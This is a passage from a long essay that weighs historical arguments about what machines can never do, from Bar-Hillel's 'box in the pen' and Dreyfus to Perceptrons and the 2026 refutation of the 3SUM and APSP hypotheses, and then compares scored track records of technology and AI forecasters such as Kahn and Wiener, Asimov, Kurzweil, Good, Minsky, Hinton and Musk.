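The Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation himself, gave a specific example of something a machine would get wrong. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) described a child looking for his toy box and finally finding it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and every reader immediately picks the enclosure. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

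Other researchers hoped that a machine could work out the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that the surrounding words help only a reader who already knows facts the text leaves out, in this case the usual sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens. A machine using a word list that links "pen" with "inkstand" would correctly take "pen" to mean the writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand", but would wrongly do the same in "The inkstand was in the pen".

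When he put this to colleagues, they asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts as they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do that.

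Today's language models translate the sentence correctly and can explain the choice by the sizes of the objects. Bar-Hillel was right that good translation needs knowledge of the world, but wrong that a machine could not have it. Engineers trained networks to predict enormous quantities of text, and the networks learned enough about boxes and pens without anyone writing the encyclopedia. The method that worked was statistical, although the report to which Bar-Hillel attached his argument, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), includes a section criticising the "Overestimation of Statistics".

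He did much better as a forecaster. Besides "imaginable", he wrote more cautiously of "the foreseeable future", and for that period he was right. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, cites a US advisory committee that found in 1966 that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon. The government then cut off funding. Bar-Hillel's practical advice was to let machines do part of the work and have a person correct the result, and translation agencies still often work this way. Like Newcomb on flight, he had good evidence that no *known* method would work, but he overstated it by ruling out every method, which in Clarke's terms was a failure of imagination.

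### Dreyfus on rules and judgement

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and expanded his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He attacked both programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules and researchers who expected such programs to match people within a generation. He saw the same pattern of quick success on simple cases followed by a stall in game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition.

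Dreyfus attributed the stall to a difference between how people and programs think. A chess master "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board and only then "counts out" particular moves. The programs could only count out, and the number of lines to examine grows exponentially with each move. With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking three moves ahead for each side means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play. Dreyfus also doubted that more rules would help, because a rule about what matters in a situation needs a second rule for when to apply it, which needs a third, whereas people just see what matters.

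Dreyfus's criticism of the programs of the time was very good. Muehlhauser judges it the most substantive critique of AI's early years and guesses that he would have found it persuasive. The histories he read support Dreyfus's criticism. Daniel Crevier, for example, wrote that the early techniques proved useless outside "carefully simplified problems in restricted areas".

Dreyfus was wrong to infer that digital computers cannot do what explicit rules cannot do. A digital computer does follow rules, but they can be rules for multiplying and adding the numbers in a simulated network. Nobody has to write rules about chess or relevance, because the network learns what is needed in training.

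Chess shows both halves of the mistake. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him. He objected, fairly, that he had been describing the programs of 1965 rather than making a prediction. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, so counting out was enough. Twenty years later DeepMind's AlphaZero, running on digital hardware, did something that looks a good deal like zeroing in. It had learned by playing against itself which moves were worth considering, and it beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining about 80,000 positions a second to its opponent's 70 million.

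In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that his argument against rule-based programs did not apply to neural networks, but he suspected that a network would need something like the brain's size, structure and initial wiring to generalise as people do. Current models have none of these, yet they hold conversations and write large programs. One can still argue that they generalise differently from people, but it is much harder to argue that this difference prevents them from doing the same work.

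### The octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument about language models, a kind of system to which Dreyfus's criticism had not applied. In *Climbing towards NLU* they defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, that is, between what people say and what they want to get across. They argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn this relation, because its training data contains the expressions but not the intents.

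In their illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. It manages small talk well. Then the other islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how it worked. Later she reports that an angry bear is chasing her and that she has some sticks. Bender and Koller held that the octopus would fail here because it doesn't know what the words refer to. They gave the bear message to GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, and its replies would not have helped the islander.

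The argument contains a thesis about meaning and a prediction that the octopus's replies will eventually reveal its lack of understanding. The prediction has failed, since current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, explain how to build a catapult from materials at hand, and turn a description of a new program into working code.

It is less clear whether this refutes the thesis, because most current models train not only on text but also on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code. Bender and Koller had expressly allowed that a system could learn meaning to the extent that such extra data represented it. A defender can therefore say that engineers gave the models some of the access to the world that the octopus lacked.

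*Emergent World Representations* (2022) tests the thesis more directly. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to suggest legal moves almost without error, and the researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity with under 2% of squares wrong. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model's moves changed to fit the new board. This shows that a sequence of symbols can carry a lot of information about what produced it, and that a learner given only the symbols can sometimes recover part of that information. Othello is an easy case, though, because the moves determine the board completely, while a text determines its writer's intentions only loosely.

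If understanding by definition requires direct contact with the world or with other people's intentions, then models trained on text alone cannot understand, but this has little bearing on what they can do.

### What a mathematical proof rules out

Turing had proved a real limit on machines in 1936, now known as the halting problem. No program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will finish or run for ever. If such a program, *H*, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, *D*, which takes the text of a program and runs *H* to predict what that program will do when given its own text. *D* then runs for ever if *H* predicts that the program will finish, and finishes if *H* predicts that it will run for ever. When *D* is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever *H* predicts, so *H* cannot exist.

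This holds for every computer that anyone will ever build, however fast. But it rules out only a single program that is right about all programs. It still allows a program that is right about most of them and reports when it cannot tell, and it allows every case in some large finite class to be settled. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, did this for all of the simplest Turing machines with five internal states, of which there are nearly 17 trillion, and had a computer check the proof. The theorem also does not show that people can do better. Turing remarked in 1950 that those who cite such limits against machines have only stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect is free of them.

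Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved narrower limits in *Perceptrons* (1969). A perceptron is an early type of neural network. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. A short proof shows that this simple form cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

- With both inputs off the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so *t* is at least 0.
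- With only one input on the answer must be "yes", so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*.
- With both on the answer must be "no", so *a* + *b* is at most *t*.

But if *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t* because *t* is not negative. The conditions contradict one another, so no choice of weights works.

Minsky and Papert then analysed perceptrons that sum the outputs of units, each of which takes input from part of an image. To tell whether the number of black points is odd or even, such a perceptron needs at least one unit that takes input from every point. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs units that take input from more points as the image grows.

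The 1969 theorems still hold, but they do not apply to networks with more layers. Such a network can solve the two-input problem with two units in its first layer, one detecting "at least one input is on" and the other "both are on", and a third unit that answers "yes" when only the first fires. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers added power, but they doubted that anyone would find a good way to train them, and wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They presented this as a judgement and called for research on it, but many readers gave it the same weight as the theorems, and money for neural networks dried up. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train the extra layers, and nearly all of today's AI descends from networks of that kind.

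### Limits that experts only believed in

Turing wrote in 1950 that conjectures do no harm "provided it is made clear which are proved facts and which are conjectures". Computer scientists have not always kept the two apart. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* cites two results together to show what computers cannot do "in principle" or "in practice". The first is that no program can decide every question of basic logic, a limit of the same kind as the halting problem. The second is that satisfiability, the problem of finding settings that make a logical formula true, is "NP-complete", meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose answers are easy to check. Satisfiability is intractable only on the unproved assumption that some of those problems have no fast solution. Even then, only the worst cases need be hard, and engineers routinely solve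 formulas with millions of variables.

In October 2026 two beliefs of this sort turned out to be false. Both were about how many steps an algorithm needs to solve a problem. In 3SUM, the problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. In all-pairs shortest paths, it is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps. After decades of failure to do much better, researchers adopted the hypotheses that no algorithm could lower either exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

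This makes no practical difference yet. Even without its enormous fixed overhead, the new method would halve the running time for 3SUM only on lists of at least about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the hypotheses ruled out *any* reduction in the exponent, so even a tiny one refutes them.

The evidence for them had looked strong, but the proved lower bounds covered only restricted kinds of algorithm. For instance, a method that solves 3SUM using only tests on up to three of the numbers at a time needs on the order of *n*² tests. By 2019 other researchers had shown that tests on six numbers at a time reduce the count to little more than *n*, which was a warning about relying on such bounds. That result did not give a fast algorithm, because it counts only the tests and not the work of choosing them. The new algorithm is outside the restricted classes.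 It turns the problem into counting triangles in a network, which it does by multiplying matrices.

Researchers had also found many "reductions", proofs that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another. Since nobody could solve the triangle problem quickly either, they read these proofs as evidence that all the problems were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that a reduction is also an algorithm. Once the triangle problem had a faster solution, the same reductions gave faster solutions to 3SUM, shortest paths and dozens of other problems.

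Those failures were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the attempts were not independent. Repeated failures lower the odds as steeply as in the first section's example only if each attempt is independent of the others. Fast matrix multiplication computes every entry of a large table, but the triangle problem needs only a few of them, so the method looked useless for it. The new algorithm takes a little-used multiplication scheme from the early 1980s and skips the steps needed only for unwanted entries. The two authors had tried the same idea with better-known schemes and failed.

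An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of Claude to check and improve some cryptographic designs that relied on a related problem being hard. Claude discovered the algorithm instead, without further human input, and the authors then simplified and extended it. Claude also checked the main results with the proof assistant Lean.

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes a similar case from that July, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about equations that mathematicians had believed for decades. Some other long-held conjectures have turned out to be true. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to help prove the four-colour conjecture, which Kempe had failed to prove.

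Some related conjectures were not refuted in October, including the one that no method for satisfiability is substantially faster than trying every combination. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that researchers had long known fast solutions to 3SUM and shortest paths on more powerful, imaginary kinds of computer, but know of no comparable ones for satisfiability. That is a reason to trust the satisfiability conjecture more than the two that were refuted, though it is not a proof.

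### When to trust an argument that something is impossible

A good first test is to look for the smallest change to a machine that would make the argument no longer apply to it. For *Perceptrons* the change was adding one more layer, and for the 3SUM lower bound it was testing more numbers at a time. Dreyfus's case stopped applying once programmers let a network learn what they could not write down. No such change exists for perpetual motion, because conservation of energy applies to wheels, magnets and anything else an inventor might try.

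Another test is whether the argument would rule out something that already exists. Newcomb had to explain why his argument did not apply to birds, and anyone who argues that no physical device can understand a sentence has to do the same for the brain. Penrose saw this and proposed that consciousness depends on non-computable physics at work in tiny structures inside brain cells. That makes his position coherent, but nobody has discovered such physics. The narrower claim that no *digital* device can understand a sentence avoids the problem, but it needs a reason why being digital matters, and Dreyfus's reason did not hold up.

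Failed attempts deserve weight if they used substantially different methods. Fifty teams using variations on one method are closer to one attempt than to fifty. When an expert says "I know of no way to do it", that is good evidence about the next few years but poor evidence about the next hundred, as Bar-Hillel's paper shows.

Finally, doubters should say in advance what would prove them wrong. Bar-Hillel met this standard better than Lucas did, even though Bar-Hillel turned out to be mistaken. Anyone with a translation program could test his claim by typing in the sentence about the box, but no machine can refute Lucas's argument.

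## Collections of old technology forecasts, scored afterwards

Scoring every prediction a forecaster made, including the dull ones, is a fairer test than listing famous mistakes. Several people have done this for books and essays from the 1940s to the 1990s. Their results range from 3% to 86% correct, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they scored.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

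In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts from industry and universities grade each forecast "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" or "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts passed, meaning that their average grade was "Okay" or better (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*).

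Albright put the success rate of forecasts about computers and communication at about 80%, against about half or less in every other field. He thought this was because computing power was already rising steadily and its cost falling, and a forecaster in 1967 could extend those trends. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the "pervasive business use of computers". The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining. An American test in 1962 had shown that nuclear explosives could dig, leaving a crater about 100 metres deep, but few people were willing to accept the fallout.

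Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities and denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But they wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they offered even money "give or take a factor of five", meaning probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they considered everything on the main list more than 83% likely, which would make them very overconfident. If they had given each innovation on that list a 90% probability, their average Brier score would have been 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

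### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to test forecasters who had not become famous for being right. He chose the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions in their non-fiction. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes the results. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction, for predictions related to technology. The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no existing trend to go by). The figures here are for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

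| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the ambiguous | Success rate if ambiguous counts as wrong | Success rate on difficult predictions (4 or 5), without the ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly forecast that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected, wrongly, that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke, who collected other people's mistaken claims that something was impossible, was right in a little less than half of his own forecasts. Heinlein did badly, and some of his correct forecasts were very easy, such as that nobody would have invented time travel.

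Most of these predictions had no date, so Arb assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Many of the verdicts therefore depend on a deadline that the writer never set.

The project took about eight weeks, and language models may make such work much faster. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried this on one newspaper article by Asimov, using OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long since surpassed. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article. The model found 15, covering ten of Arb's, and gave seven of those ten the same score. Where the scores differed, the model's were generally harsher, even though Spicer had adjusted its instructions to bring its results closer to Arb's. The number of predictions it found in the article also varied between runs, from 12 to 17. Human readers have a similar difficulty, because they too have to decide where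 one prediction stops and the next begins.

### Why Kurzweil gets both 86% and 7%

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts by extending exponential trends in computing. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years in great detail, and people have scored its predictions more often than those of any other book of its kind.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) scored his own 147 predictions about 2009. He found 115 correct and another 12 "essentially correct", or 86% in total. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the same material into 172 statements and asked volunteers to score them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu scored a list of Kurzweil's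 predictions from Wikipedia.

| Who marked | What they marked | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions about 2009 | 86% | 14% (12% "partially correct") |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same statements | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | about 24% | about 66% |
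| Luu | 59 predictions, most of them about 2019 | 7% | 93% |

The 86% and the 7% come from different lists. Luu used the Wikipedia list because the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited it to support the 86%, but Kurzweil had calculated that figure from his own list, which covered only 2009. The volunteers also found the predictions for 2019 much worse than those for 2009, so a list of mostly later predictions was bound to score lower.

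Kurzweil's allowance for late predictions explains less of his score than one might expect. He labelled predictions "essentially correct" if he thought they would come true within a year or two, and without them he would still score 78%. He defends the practice with a bet he made in 2002 that a computer would pass the Turing test (passing for human in conversation) by 2029. If one passes in 2033, he argues, he will lose the money but his vision of the future will still have been right, because his critics think he is off by centuries. That is a good answer to somebody who said "never". But Kurzweil also writes that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and a forecast that is four years off could be ruinous for an inventor.

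Vague wording matters more. Kurzweil marked as correct his prediction that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". His evidence included phones in people's pockets and a range of clothes with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets.

Scores also depend heavily on whether partial credit is given. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009, computers with sharp displays would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to thin books. He marked this "essentially correct", citing e-readers, a computer worn on the wrist and the iPod nano, which was not much larger than a credit card. He did not name a computer the size of a ring. Luu accepted only the book-sized computers and marked the prediction false, because it joined the sizes with "and".

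The prediction scores 0 under a strict rule that requires every part to be true by the date. Another rule gives a quarter of a point for each correct size and an eighth for a near miss. Under that rule, the prediction scores 0.375, with a quarter for the book size and an eighth for the credit-card size. Kurzweil counts it as a full success in his tally.

Splitting a sentence can have the same effect. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the 2013 volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, but complained that the second was trivial. Splitting the sentence makes it half right, whereas it would be wrong if scored as a single prediction.

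People tend to be generous when they score their own forecasts. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines rated 66% of his group's 1990s forecasts "correct" and another 22% "essentially correct". The combined total is slightly higher than the one Kurzweil gave himself.

### "Fine" or poor

Karnofsky concluded that the record of past futurists looks "fine". The three writers mostly guessed, without giving reasons or probabilities, yet two of them were right about half the time on questions whose answers were often far from obvious. He inferred that careful modern forecasts about advanced AI deserve to be taken at least as seriously. He granted that past forecasters were often overconfident, but he thinks overconfident forecasters can still make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of coming true.

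Luu came to nearly the opposite conclusion after scoring predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Besides Kurzweil's 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997), and the business author Patrick Dixon scored 10% on *Futurewise* (1998). Several others had made too few clear predictions to score. Luu blamed the low scores on shallow knowledge of the subjects and a habit of extending trends without asking what drove them. Dixon, for example, saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a great many of them by 2005.

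Luu accused Karnofsky of scoring the forecasts too generously. Arb had marked as correct some statements that could hardly have been false, such as one that something "may well" happen, and Karnofsky had left near misses out of the calculation, whereas Luu would count them as wrong. On the figures in the table above, counting every ambiguous case as wrong, which is harsher than Luu proposed, lowers Asimov's score from 44% to 35% and Clarke's from 47% to 40%. Luu accepts that even under stricter marking, the three writers did much better than the futurists on the Wikipedia list.

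Luu also objects to excusing a low score because the predictions were bold, unless the successful ones were bold too. Kurzweil's successes on the Wikipedia list were mostly dull, such as the forecast of no global economic collapse. The objection also applies to Heinlein, who got one difficult prediction right and 16 wrong. It does not apply to Asimov or Clarke, who did slightly better on the difficult predictions than on the rest, though the scorers judged difficulty with hindsight.

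Luu was less persuasive about the 2020 marks. About 12% of the volunteers' individual marks were "true", but only three of the 105 statements, or 3%, had an average mark that rounds to "true". Luu prefers the 3% and calls the 12% meaningless because volunteers could skip statements, but most volunteers marked all 105. Averaging also pulls results towards the middle of the scale, so only 32 statements, or 30%, count as "false" by Luu's method, although about half of the individual marks were "false".

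Luu used forecasters with deep knowledge of their field to show that better forecasting is possible. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right, and thought people had marked him too generously. But Luu chose these forecasters from memory, and admits that this may have favoured those already known to have done well.

The two sides disagree partly because they want different things from a forecast. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would read most books on screens. A publisher who stopped printing that year would have gone out of business, while one who merely prepared for e-books would have done well. Luu's marks are the better guide when deciding whether to stake a business on a forecast, and Karnofsky's when deciding whether to prepare for it.

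We can't tell from either what a good score would be, because nobody in 1964 or 1999 asked ordinary educated people to judge the same statements in advance. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives this as one of several reasons why we learn so little from old forecasts. He looked for a large and varied study of forecasts ten or more years ahead that avoided such problems, and found none. Karnofsky notes that two other studies in Muehlhauser's survey had success rates of 76% and 37%, but those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were.

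Many old forecasts are also too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, but no one can say how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Even a precise forecast needs a scoring rule. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the measured figure was about 370. The forecast level was only 3% too high, but the level was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast overstated the rise by a quarter.

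### Whether futurists get the technology right and the date wrong

In *Futurism's Track Record* (2014), Muehlhauser gave his impression from reading histories of invention that educated people almost always greatly underrate what will become feasible. He thought futurists judge feasibility much better but expect things too soon. He also thought that futurists, like everyone else, are bad at predicting which inventions will sell and how society will change.

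Arb's data support the last of these claims. Excluding ambiguous cases, the three writers were right in 51% of their predictions about what technology would be able to do, but in only 35% of those about its effects on the economy or culture. For example, the nuclear excavation that Kahn and Wiener forecast worked, but hardly anyone wanted it.

The claim that futurists expect things too soon has mixed support. A Scientific American review of Asimov's 1964 predictions concluded that "almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than sci-fi writers imagine". Kurzweil expected driverless cars by 2009 and machines that made their own art and music by 2019. Both arrived late but are now in use. He also expected carbon nanotube computer chips by 2019, but they have still not replaced silicon. One reader of Armstrong's 2013 assessment remarked that Kurzweil had done better on software than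 on hardware or biology, and that still looks right. But Fye and colleagues found in a 2013 study, listed in Muehlhauser's survey, that technology forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Arb's collection cannot settle the question because Arb supplied most of the dates.

A reader of Muehlhauser's post, citing Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits*, objected that the evidence points to a simpler conclusion: most technological predictions are wrong, whoever makes them, and excessive optimism is more common than excessive caution. That may be true, but collections like these would give the same impression even if it were not. A forecast that something will happen by a certain year fails only if it happens late or never, so a forecast that was too cautious counts as a success. Kurzweil, for example, predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998.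 One did so in 1997, so his prediction counts as correct even though it was slightly too cautious. The collections also leave out inventions that nobody predicted.

None of these collections includes educated opinion, so they cannot show whether educated people underrate what is feasible. Muehlhauser's evidence for this is indirect. He points out that in 1955 very few intellectuals, apart from Turing and a handful of others, thought machines could ever match human intelligence, and that the proportion has grown ever since. Progress in AI has strengthened his case on that subject, but AI is only one subject, and a striking success. Testing the general claim would require a collection of everything that educated people of the 1950s considered unfeasible, including what is still unfeasible today.

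### The missing forecasts that something would not happen

These collections contain very few forecasts that something would *not* happen, which is their main gap for anyone who wants to know how far to trust a doubter. Kahn and Wiener did include ten "radical possibilities" that they did not expect by 2000, "or perhaps ever", among them antigravity and travel to other stars. They were right about all ten, but most of their readers would have done as well. Asimov's forecast that no one would have landed on Mars by 2014 was better, because he made it at the height of the race to the Moon.

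Most pessimists predict disasters rather than doubt inventions, so their forecasts are little use for judging scepticism about technology. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, for example, forecast mass famine in 1968 and wrote that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". The death rate fell, partly because farmers learned to grow much more food.

The nearest thing to a doubter's record in Luu's review is that of the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. He usually bets against people who predict some dramatic change. One of his wins was close. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020. Caplan also chooses which bets to take, so his record shows that he is good at spotting overstatement, and says much less about how often doubters in general are right. (Luu marked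 the predictions of an AI sceptic in 2026, but that too is one person's record.)

Someone who denied every forecast in these collections would have been right about 55% of Kahn and Wiener's innovations, about two-thirds of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 and 93% of the predictions on Luu's list, without knowing anything about technology. That person would also have dismissed lasers, satellite television and the office computer, and would have scored the same whether they meant "not by 2000" or "never". A real doubter would need to beat those figures to show any skill.

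## Individual predictions about AI, from 1957 to 2026

Optimists and doubters have both been making public forecasts about AI for long enough that anyone can compare what each person predicted, and for what date, with what happened. The optimists' record is longer, and their early forecasts were poor.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music of "considerable aesthetic value". In the same talk he said that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as people do, but gave no date. No computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

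The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, revised his dates several times, and Muehlhauser tracked them down.

| Year | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979, with a range of roughly 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine that could be taught to redesign itself, followed by an explosion in science | 1978 |
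| 1965 | A machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity | More likely than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | The same | About 1994, give or take ten years |

All four forecasts failed, but Good lengthened his estimate in response to the lack of progress. In 1962 he thought the machine was 16 years away, and in 1970 he thought it was 24.

Marvin Minsky, who later co-wrote *Perceptrons*, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain out of reach of machines. If a generation is thirty years, his deadline was 1997, when the best chess computer could only play chess. His 1967 description fits the AI of 2026 fairly well, but that took about twice as long as he predicted.

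The early researchers went wrong partly because many of them thought that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, so that other abilities would follow. Deep Blue played great chess by brute-force search, which was little help with anything else. Some researchers also expected to learn within a few years how people think, and then to copy it.

### Hype that grew in the retelling

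Muehlhauser concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. One of his examples is Simon's statement in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In context, Simon also expected people to keep many jobs, including driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

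That defence is weaker than it looks. Simon's argument was about comparative advantage, the principle that people will do the jobs in which the machines' lead is smallest, even if machines could do every job. He could consistently believe that machines would be *able* to do everything by 1980 and that people would still have work. The context softens his forecast about employment, but not the one about technology. (His guess about which jobs would stay human the longest has aged well.)

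In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". Minsky denied it as soon as he saw it in print and later said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Other errors in the article give good reason to believe Minsky. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of Shakey, a Stanford robot. He also wrote that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without help, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

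Minsky recalled that he and another pioneer, John McCarthy, had agreed at the time that an intelligent machine would take "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying anything like this before 1977, so they may have come to this view later. The range is also so wide that it is nearly impossible to get wrong and no use for planning.

Some people were cautious even at the peak. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much military thinking on their own before 1980. He allowed that the period in which people and computers would have to work together might last ten years or five hundred. After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow business problems.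 One of them, which configured orders for a computer manufacturer, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. For several decades, then, most AI researchers did not promise human-level machines, contrary to the claim that they have been promising them "in twenty years" ever since the 1950s.

### Hinton's radiologists and Musk's moving deadline

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who made backpropagation work, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the prediction as a miss, with 2021 as the deadline.

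Within five years, programs matched radiologists at some narrow tasks, such as spotting particular diseases on one kind of scan. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, compare the images with the patient's history, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the result. Hospitals have kept hiring radiologists. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The advice was still bad, because a student who followed it would have needlessly given up a well-paid career.

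Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, offered to bet him $1 million that he was wrong. Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh then offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk did not respond, and 2025 ended without such a system.

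By June 2026 Musk's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the range and flexibility of human intelligence, was the end of 2026, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. On 31 August he posted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, calls this the old prediction with the date quietly moved, and again offers a million dollars. The new claim differs slightly because it leaves out physical work. But Musk's estimate of the remaining wait has hardly changed, whereas Good's grew when the machines failed to arrive. Musk expected to wait about 20 months in April 2024 and 16 months in August 2026.

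Marcus was clearly right about 2025. He also offered to bet against a more cautious forecast of Musk's, which may turn out differently. In 2022 Musk said he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered the bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. That date is still three years off, and it looks much more reasonable now than when Musk gave it.

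### Caplan's exams and Marcus's wall

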